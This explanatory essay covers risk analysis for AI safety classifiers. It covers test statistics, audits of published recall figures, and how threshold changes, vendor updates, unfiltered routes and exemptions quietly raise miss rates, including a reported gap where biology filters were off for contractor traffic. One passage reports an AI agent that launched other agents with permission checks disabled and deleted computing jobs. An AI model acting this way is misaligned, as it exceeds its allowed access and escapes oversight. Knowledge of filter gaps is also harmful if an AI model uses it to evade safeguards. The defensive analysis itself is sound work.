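The unit is especially important for biological weapons. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps, so it worries less about a single missed answer. The calculation for ten answers in a row supports this reasoning, but it overstates the filter's protection, because a disguise that works once will often work again.

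### What a small test can show

Suppose a filter catches all n harmful examples in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The table gives exact bounds, including for tests with a few misses.

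| Harmful examples tested | Upper bound, none missed | Upper bound, 1 missed | Upper bound, 3 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |

The same bounds apply to false positives, with harmless examples in place of harmful ones.

These bounds assume that the examples are independent and resemble the harm the filter will face. If a team made 300 prompts by rewording 30 originals, the test might be little more informative than one with 30 prompts, and the bound would rise from 1% to almost 10%. Determined attackers also search for requests that the filter misses, so it will miss a larger share of their requests than it did in testing.

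Choosing the threshold on the test data flatters the result. Suppose a team scores 100 harmful texts and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The filter is certain to catch all 100, but on new texts of the same kind it will miss about 1% on average. In general, if the team picks the highest threshold that misses only k of n harmful texts, the average miss rate on new texts is:

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

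With one miss allowed in 100, the test shows a miss rate of 1% and the true rate averages about 2%.

Picking the best of several classifiers has a similar effect. If ten versions each have a true miss rate of 2% and make independent mistakes, there is a 76% chance that at least one catches all 100 test examples. The team would choose that version and report no misses. To get a fair figure, it has to test the chosen version and threshold on new examples.

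### Auditing three published figures

The table compares three published recall figures with the list. For ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, the table covers only the second stage of the filter.

| | Nuclear classifier, 2025 | ChatGPT agent's biology monitor, 2025 | GPT-5.6's biology filter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.8% | 83.8% | 94.8% |
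| Threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version | Not stated | Launch version | Launch version, three models together |
| Definition of harm | Unpublished list of indicators | Published summary of categories | Examples of blocked categories |
| Test data | Over 300 synthetic prompts | Hard cases, number not stated | Real and synthetic cases, number not stated |
| Unit | Prompt or exchange, unclear | Prompts and answers together | Prompt, answer and overall |
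| Action | Flags conversations | Blocks | Blocks |
| Traffic covered | An unstated percentage | All | All |
| False positives | None in the test | Only precision, 64.7% | Not stated |
| Sampling error | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic built the nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which spent a year testing Claude and then supplied a list of warning signs. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) repeated the two main results, a 94.8% detection rate and no false positives. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

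Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 300 prompts were harmless, but the number can be estimated from its other figures. The classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, and every error was a miss, so misses made up 3.8% of all prompts. They made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which means about 73% of all prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were harmful and about 80 were harmless.

The classifier wrongly flagged none of 80 harmless prompts, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, if users sent 10,000 harmless questions about nuclear topics a day, it would wrongly flag 370 of them. The miss rate is also uncertain, with a 95% range from about 3% to 9%. Anthropic refined its approach over several rounds of testing and doesn't say whether the final figures came from new prompts, so the figures may somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy.

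Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions. The test was too small to support this, and in use the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no miss rate or false-positive rate for real traffic.

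OpenAI published more about ChatGPT agent's filter in July 2025. For the first stage, which only recognises biology, it chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology text, and the stage reached 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. OpenAI tested the second stage, the reasoning monitor in the table, on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Its miss rate of 16.2% on these deliberately hard cases is probably higher than it would be on undisguised requests. Multiplying the two stages' recalls, 96.0% and 83.8%, does not give the whole filter's recall, because OpenAI measured them on different texts.

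The monitor's precision doesn't reveal its false-positive rate either. If h is the share of harmful items in the test set:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

With the monitor's figures, this gives 46% if half of the test items were harmful and 11% if a fifth were. OpenAI doesn't report what share was harmful. It acknowledges that it accepted lower precision in return for higher recall, and that the filter would sometimes block safe uses.

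In April 2026, OpenAI gave no recall figure for GPT-5.5's biology filter. It reported that the final configuration blocked all the serious biology jailbreaks that its testers had found and verified. OpenAI already knew about these attacks, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't confirm that the final cybersecurity safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

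The GPT-5.6 card reports that the biology filter caught 87.7% of harmful prompts, 89.7% of harmful answers and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that the filter caught either the prompt or the answer, the miss rate would be 12.3% × 10.3%, or 1.3%, if the two checks failed independently. The reported rate is 5.2%, so the checks probably tend to fail on the same exchanges. The rise from 83.8% in 2025 to 94.8% isn't evidence of progress, because the earlier figure covers only one stage of a filter and comes from different test data.

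OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that measured both misses and false refusals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent Astra harmless requests and ones it thought a model should refuse.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

The miss rate halved, but false refusals rose almost fivefold. In the bell-curve model from the earlier sections, Sol's figures correspond to a separation of about 2.7 and Astra's to about 2.6. A stricter threshold could therefore explain the whole change, with no improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A reader who saw only the miss rates could not tell this.

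However, the comparison may not be fair. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Sol for which OpenAI had switched off its biology filters. If Sol's figures come from that assessment, the table compares a model without filters to a model with them. Both rows also include refusals by the models themselves, so neither gives the error rates of a filter alone.

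### What EU law asks of stated accuracy

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions of use to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A shop's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

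Article 15 doesn't mention thresholds, so a provider could perhaps comply by declaring a recall of 94.8% and explaining what recall means. Under the Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, providers should communicate the figures without misleading statements. A regulator could argue that stating recall without a threshold or a false-positive rate is misleading, but introductory text guides interpretation and doesn't create duties.

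The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually determine what a provider has to state. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, treats the accuracy requirement as an open question, largely because the Act covers so many techniques and uses.

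### The chatbot's line, completed

The shop's FMEA listed the control as "output filter" and gave it a detection rating of 3. The table shows that line rewritten for the larger invented service, which handles 10 million exchanges a day. Without a filter, the model is assumed to give dangerous instructions in 100 of them. The version, dates and test sizes are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
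| Failure mode | Model gives dangerous instructions |
| Severity | 9 |
| Control | Output filter, classifier version 4.2 |
| Threshold | 1.645 standard deviations above the average harmless score |
| Definition of harm | Dangerous-instructions policy of 1 September 2026 |
| Test data | 1,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless exchanges from August 2026, none used for tuning |
| Unit scored | Whole exchange |
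| Action | Refusal before the user sees any of the answer |
| Traffic covered | All exchanges |
| False-positive rate | 5% (95% range 4.7% to 5.3%) |
| Miss rate | 0.9% (9 of 1,000, upper bound 1.6%) |
| Expected result per 10 million exchanges | About 1 missed harm and 500,000 false refusals |
| Detection rating | 3, under the team's rule that the upper bound must be below 2% |

Just under one missed harm a day adds up to about 330 a year. The estimate of 100 harmful exchanges a day is probably the least reliable number behind the threshold, because it can't be measured by testing the classifier. If the true figure were 1,000, the filter would miss about nine a day at the same miss rate.

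The completed line also shows the rate of false refusals that comes with the low miss rate. A manager who knows that the service limits false refusals to 0.05% can see that this line describes a different filter from the one in use. At the service's actual threshold of 3.291, the same classifier would let through about 24 harmful exchanges a day, and the team's rule would no longer allow a detection rating of 3.

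## How later changes make an approved risk analysis wrong

Suppose the invented service launches with the filter described in its completed FMEA line, set at a threshold of 1.645. The filter misses 0.9% of harmful exchanges. It also refuses 5% of harmless ones, or 500,000 a day, and complaints arrive within hours. The product team raises the threshold to 2.669, which reduces false refusals to 0.38% and stops most of the complaints.

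The miss rate is now 9.2%, ten times the rate that the risk team approved. Over a year, more than 3,300 harmful exchanges get through instead of about 330. The risk team's rule allows a detection rating of 3 only when the miss rate is very likely below 2%, so the rating is wrong. But nobody has edited the FMEA, so it still lists a miss rate of 0.9% and a rating of 3.

### Why nobody notices

The service's software counts blocks automatically, and nearly all of them are false refusals, so within a day managers see the total fall from about 500,000 to 38,000. Misses have also risen from about one a day to nine, but to learn this, somebody would have to find the harmful exchanges among the millions that the filter passed. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen passed exchanges every day would find a missed harmful exchange about once every three years at the new threshold and about once every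 28 years at the old one, so the reviewer couldn't tell the two settings apart in any useful time.

The number of harmful exchanges blocked doesn't reveal the problem either, because it falls only from 99 to 91 a day, a drop that normal variation would hide. Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, rises twelvefold, so a manager who judged the filter by that measure would conclude that the change had improved it.

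Users complain about false refusals but not about missed harm, so a filter tends to become more lenient over time. Suppose a vendor ships eight updates to the classifier, and each moves every score by 0.3 standard deviations, four of them up and four down. Each upward shift increases refusals, so users complain and the team raises the threshold to compensate. The team doesn't correct the downward shifts because nobody complains about them. By the end, the shifts in score have cancelled out, but the threshold is 1.2 standard deviations higher and the filter misses about 12% of harm.

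### Changes that leave the threshold alone

The miss rate can also rise while the threshold stays at 1.645. Each row below starts from the approved setting and makes one change.

| Change | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.9% |
| New classifier version scores every text 1 standard deviation lower | 0.41% | 8.8% |
| A tenth of harmful traffic is in a language the classifier reads badly | 5% | 2.8% |
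| 5% of all traffic bypasses the filter | 4.75% | 5.9% |
| New policy permits a tenth of what used to count as harmful | Lower | 0.9% by the new policy, 10.8% by the old |
| Vendor's new default switches the filter off | 0% | 100% |

Keeping an old threshold for a new version of the classifier can do almost as much damage as the product team did. In the second row, users see far fewer refusals and will probably think the new classifier is better. In the worst case that Shire and Kim found, described earlier, an update raised false positives instead, which users would have reported quickly. Companies also choose to update classifiers often. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said it would regularly update its classifiers with data on newly discovered attacks. This makes sense, but it means that a recall figure for one version soon describes a classifier that is no longer in use.

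Traffic can shift without any action by the deployer. In the third row, the harmful texts in the new language score only 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, instead of 4. The filter misses about 20% of these texts and 0.9% of the other harmful texts. The false-positive rate stays the same in this example, so the deployer can't detect the problem from the daily count of refusals.

For traffic that bypasses the filter, the miss rate follows from a short formula, where b is the share of harmful traffic that takes the unfiltered route and m is the filter's own miss rate:

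overall miss rate = b + (1 − b) × m

With 5% of the traffic unfiltered and a classifier that misses 0.9% of harmful requests in the rest, the overall miss rate is 5% + 95% × 0.9%, or 5.9%. A better classifier would hardly improve this, because even one that missed nothing would leave the overall rate at 5%. A small gap can also matter a lot if attackers learn about it. If half of the harmful traffic moved to the unfiltered route, the service would miss about half of all harmful traffic.

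Exemptions work the same way, except that somebody grants them deliberately. If the list of exemptions grows after the approval, the risk analysis may no longer hold. A risk team might accept exemptions for 20 vetted laboratories and never hear that the sales team has since added 500 customers. Anthropic's 2024 plans describe vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who need looser safeguards. This is reasonable if somebody does the vetting and it would stop the people that the filter would have stopped.

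A new definition of harm is the hardest change to judge because the old and new miss rates can both be correct. Anthropic similarly changed one of its capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as a greater risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

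thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only one of the ways in which a model could help, and argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a decision under it is near. Readers can at least have this argument, because Anthropic recorded the change. The web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, lists eight versions since September 2023 with the date on which each took effect, and offers marked-up comparisons for half of them. Anthropic publishes no such history for the thresholds of its filters.

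### When the vendor changes the filter

A deployer that uses another company's classifier may not know when it has changed. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so customers' own rules based on its scores may need recalibration over time. A developer who requests "omni-moderation-latest" gets whichever version is current. OpenAI has also offered a dated version, which lets customers choose when to switch and test the new scores first.

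Google has changed the default safety settings of its Gemini models between versions. Developers can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In early Gemini 1.5 models, these filters by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. From the later 1.5 models on, the default was to block nothing, and for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 it was "off". A developer who relied on the defaults could therefore lose these filters by changing only the model's name. The models can still refuse harmful requests, and Google keeps some protections that developers can't adjust, such as those for child safety. But a risk analysis that relied on the default filters would be wrong after the upgrade.

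A vendor can also close a service. Many websites and researchers use Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score comments for toxicity. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026. A site that hides comments scoring above 0.8 will need another classifier, and a score of 0.8 from the replacement may mean something quite different. If the site hasn't switched by the day the service closes and its software publishes comments that have no score, the miss rate becomes 100% that day.

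### Anthropic's two Risk Reports

Anthropic has documented a large failure of this general kind in its own safeguards. One of the risks assessed in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the current version of its policy, is that individuals or small groups with limited resources could use Claude to get known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For the more capable models, the listed protections include real-time classifiers, which outsiders had tested through bug bounties, and manual vetting of users exempt from those classifiers. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

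Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) corrected that rating. The company had discovered that its blocking classifiers for biology had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time, and that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

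The cause was a software flag, meant for internal use only, that stopped the classifiers from blocking. It also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that only the vendors who supplied the contractors had vetted them. Many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with limited resources. The contractors were therefore effectively exempt without the manual vetting that the February report had credited.

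Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as low instead of very low. It acknowledges that its earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) describes the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible.

In this case, some traffic never reached the classifiers. Anthropic hadn't made them more lenient, and as far as anyone has reported, they worked as well as before on the traffic that did reach them. A bypass lets through all the harmful texts in the traffic it affects, whereas a higher threshold lets through only the lowest-scoring ones. The timing also differs from the invented example, in which the product team made a correct FMEA wrong. Anthropic's February report was wrong from the start, because the gap was already nine months old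 when Anthropic published it.

In both cases, the written analysis assumed a stronger filter than the running system had, and no routine check compared the analysis with the system. Both also led to fewer refusals, which nobody complains about. Retesting the classifiers would have revealed the product team's change, but it couldn't have revealed the gap, because the classifiers would have passed.

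Anthropic could have noticed the gap because the record from these platforms contained no flags. If the filter had flagged only 0.05% of the contractors' exchanges, the share of queries that the company's newest system flagged in testing, it would have produced more than 60,000 flags in eleven months. An alarm for busy platforms with no flags could have revealed the gap within days.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the human side of the conversations for harmful biology. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or bad ends but no clearly concerning misuse.

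The result is reassuring but not conclusive. The published accounts give no miss rate for Sonnet 5 on this task, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much it would have missed. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic writes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A request for dangerous biology would have looked like ordinary work in that role. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that red-teaming accounted for, finding nothing in them is still compatible with about 34 bad ones among the 378.

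Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes an attacker would need repeated help over weeks. Short conversations don't rule out repeated help, though, since the contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each. thezvi also doubts that an attacker would need repeated help, arguing that somebody stuck at a single step might need only one good answer.

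Other safeguards at Anthropic had failed without anyone noticing. According to thezvi, filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. ai.rud.is describes an AI agent that followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring didn't cover these agents or the employee's other AI use, and Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted many computing jobs.

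Anthropic concludes that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In its report on the same safeguards, it had already warned that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" and promised to monitor whether the report's main points still held. The gap shows that this promise is hard to keep without a list of every route into the model. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's competitors has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic is more careless than they are.

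### Change control in other industries

Reducing false alarms can be dangerous if engineers don't check the safeguards that remain. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, Uber's developers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second after it recognised a danger. This delay gave the software time to check its conclusion or the human operator time to take over. The car recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited for one second.

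The delay made safety depend more on the operator. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and it disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The operator was looking at her phone. The investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Braking earlier might not have saved Herzberg, because Uber had also designed the car not to brake hard when hard braking couldn't prevent a collision. Uber's developers knew they were delaying a safeguard, unlike the product team in the invented example. But they too reduced a false-alarm problem by relying more on something that nobody had shown to be reliable.

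Rules have governed such changes at chemical plants for decades. The US process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts up, and update the safety documents. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. A deployer has to measure both error rates again before it can know whether a new classifier version is a replacement in kind.

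IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, covers trip points and bypasses, which closely resemble a filter's settings. A trip point is the pressure or temperature at which the system shuts a process down. Engineers have to record trip points in the system's safety specification and analyse the effect on safety before changing the system. A bypass switches off a safety device, for instance during maintenance. A plant may keep running with a device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. Somebody has to authorise and log each bypass. By these standards, the flag on Anthropic's contractor traffic was a bypass with no log entry and no adequate substitute.

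These rules assume that changes are fairly rare, but a classifier may change every week. The US Food and Drug Administration has addressed the same problem in medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and the risks of those changes. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

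The EU's AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a provider had declared a miss rate of 0.9% and an unplanned threshold change raised it to 9.2%, there would be a good case for calling the change substantial. A provider could try to avoid reassessment by declaring in advance that the threshold might be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. An assessor should reject such a plan because it would allow both a strict filter and a nearly useless one. Most chatbots would fall outside these rules, so their deployers would have to adopt change control voluntarily.

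### A procedure for filters

For a content filter, the procedure can be short. The deployer first records the threshold in the same file as the classifier and policy versions, gives every change a number, date and author, and cites that number in the FMEA. A program can then compare the file with the running service every day and alert the risk team to any difference.

The risk team also approves a band within which the product team may move the threshold on its own. In the invented example, the rule for a detection rating of 3 sets the top of the band. The filter can miss at most 12 of 1,000 harmful test examples, because 13 misses would push the upper bound on the miss rate above 2%. A miss rate of 1.2% corresponds to a threshold of about 1.74. If the service also limits false positives to 6%, the threshold can't go below about 1.55. Raising the threshold from 1.55 to 1.74 lowers the false-positive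 rate from 6% to about 4.1%. Lowering that rate to 0.38% would require a threshold above the band, so the product team would need the risk team's approval.

The team should define the band by error rates as well as scores, since a score of 1.74 could correspond to different error rates after an update. It therefore needs a fixed set of test examples to rerun at every change. Scoring the 21,000 test exchanges behind the FMEA line takes as much computing power as about three minutes of the service's normal traffic. Rerunning the tests when the product team raised the threshold to 2.669 would have shown misses on the harmful set rising from 9 to about 92 before any user was affected.

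As developers get to know the examples in a fixed test set, they may end up training the classifier to pass them, so the team should keep some examples hidden. The team should put new attacks in a second set and report those results separately. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a higher miss rate came from a worse classifier or a harder test. The team should also list which examples the old version caught and the new one missed, because two versions can both miss nine examples even though the second can no longer recognise a particular kind of attack.

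Each test report has to give both the false-positive and false-negative rates, because the false-positive rate alone would have made the product team's change look like an improvement with no downside.

None of this detects traffic that bypasses the filter, so the deployer needs to check coverage separately. Each day, it can send a known harmful test request along every route into the model, including those for contractors, internal tools and exempt customers, and confirm that the filter acts or that the exemption is on the list. It can also compare how many exchanges the main model handled with how many the classifier scored. The count for the main model should come from a system that the filter's settings can't affect, because in the contractor case one flag turned off both the classifiers and their log.

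The FMEA line for the invented service would then need a few more fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Filter settings, revision 17 |
| Approved band | Threshold 1.55 to 1.74, at most 12 misses in 1,000, at most 6% false positives |
| Last test | 1 September 2026, 9 misses in 1,000, 5% false positives |
| Routes covered | Website, app, developer interface, contractor platform |
| Exemptions | 20 vetted laboratories, next review in December |
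| Approver for changes outside the band | Head of risk |

Several events should send the analysis back to the approver:

- either error rate leaves the band when the team reruns the test set
- the vendor changes a default, retires a version or announces that the service will close
- the policy's definition of harm changes, in which case the team scores the old and new filters against both definitions
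- somebody adds a route into the model or an exemption
- a route produces no flags, or a test request gets through
- refusals fall sharply without an approved change

Many teams have an alarm for a sudden rise in refusals, but few would treat a fall as an emergency. In the invented example, a drop from 500,000 refusals a day to 38,000 was the only visible sign that the filter was letting through ten times as much of the harmful content.

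Small deployers will find some of this difficult. The cleaning-products shop is unlikely to have 1,000 harmful questions, and it can't inspect its vendor's classifier. It could still write 100 harmful questions, keep the classifier on one version where possible, and rerun the questions every week. If the classifier missed none of them, the shop could claim only that the miss rate is probably below 3%, but it would find out at the next weekly run if a new default had switched the filter off.

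### When a change can't wait

The main objection to requiring a review before any change is that attackers can act while a fix is awaiting approval. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak on a Saturday, the rule could leave the filter vulnerable until Monday.

Change control can be looser for lowering a threshold than for raising it. For a given classifier, a lower threshold never lets more harm through, so the staff on duty can lower it at once and have the change reviewed afterwards. If they lowered the invented filter's threshold from 1.645 to 1.0, the miss rate on known kinds of harm would fall to 0.1%, but the service would refuse 16% of harmless exchanges, or 1.6 million a day, so the emergency setting should expire after a few days unless the approver extends it. The staff should also be allowed to raise the threshold back to 1.645 but no higher, because a team facing complaints about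 so many refusals will be tempted to raise it too far.

Some changes that seem to tighten a filter can weaken protection. If a filter sends doubtful exchanges to human reviewers, a lower threshold can send them more than they can handle, and they may then miss harm they would have caught before. A retrained classifier may block the new jailbreak but get worse at recognising older attacks. Anthropic's plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks allow for this by combining fast retraining with validation and testing. If no patch is ready, the company would adjust the model's prompts to reinforce its safety rules. A team that retrains in an emergency can run the fixed test set in minutes, so the need for speed isn't a good reason to skip it.

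Delays in loosening the threshold are a more serious problem. If the product team had waited a week for permission to raise the threshold to 2.669, the service would have wrongly refused about 3.2 million more exchanges and stopped about 58 more harmful ones. The wait would have been worthwhile only if one miss is worse than about 56,000 false refusals. That is very probably true for instructions that could help somebody kill thousands of people, but not for rude jokes. For rude jokes, the approver could reasonably let the product team change the threshold the same day, with the new miss rate entered in the FMEA.
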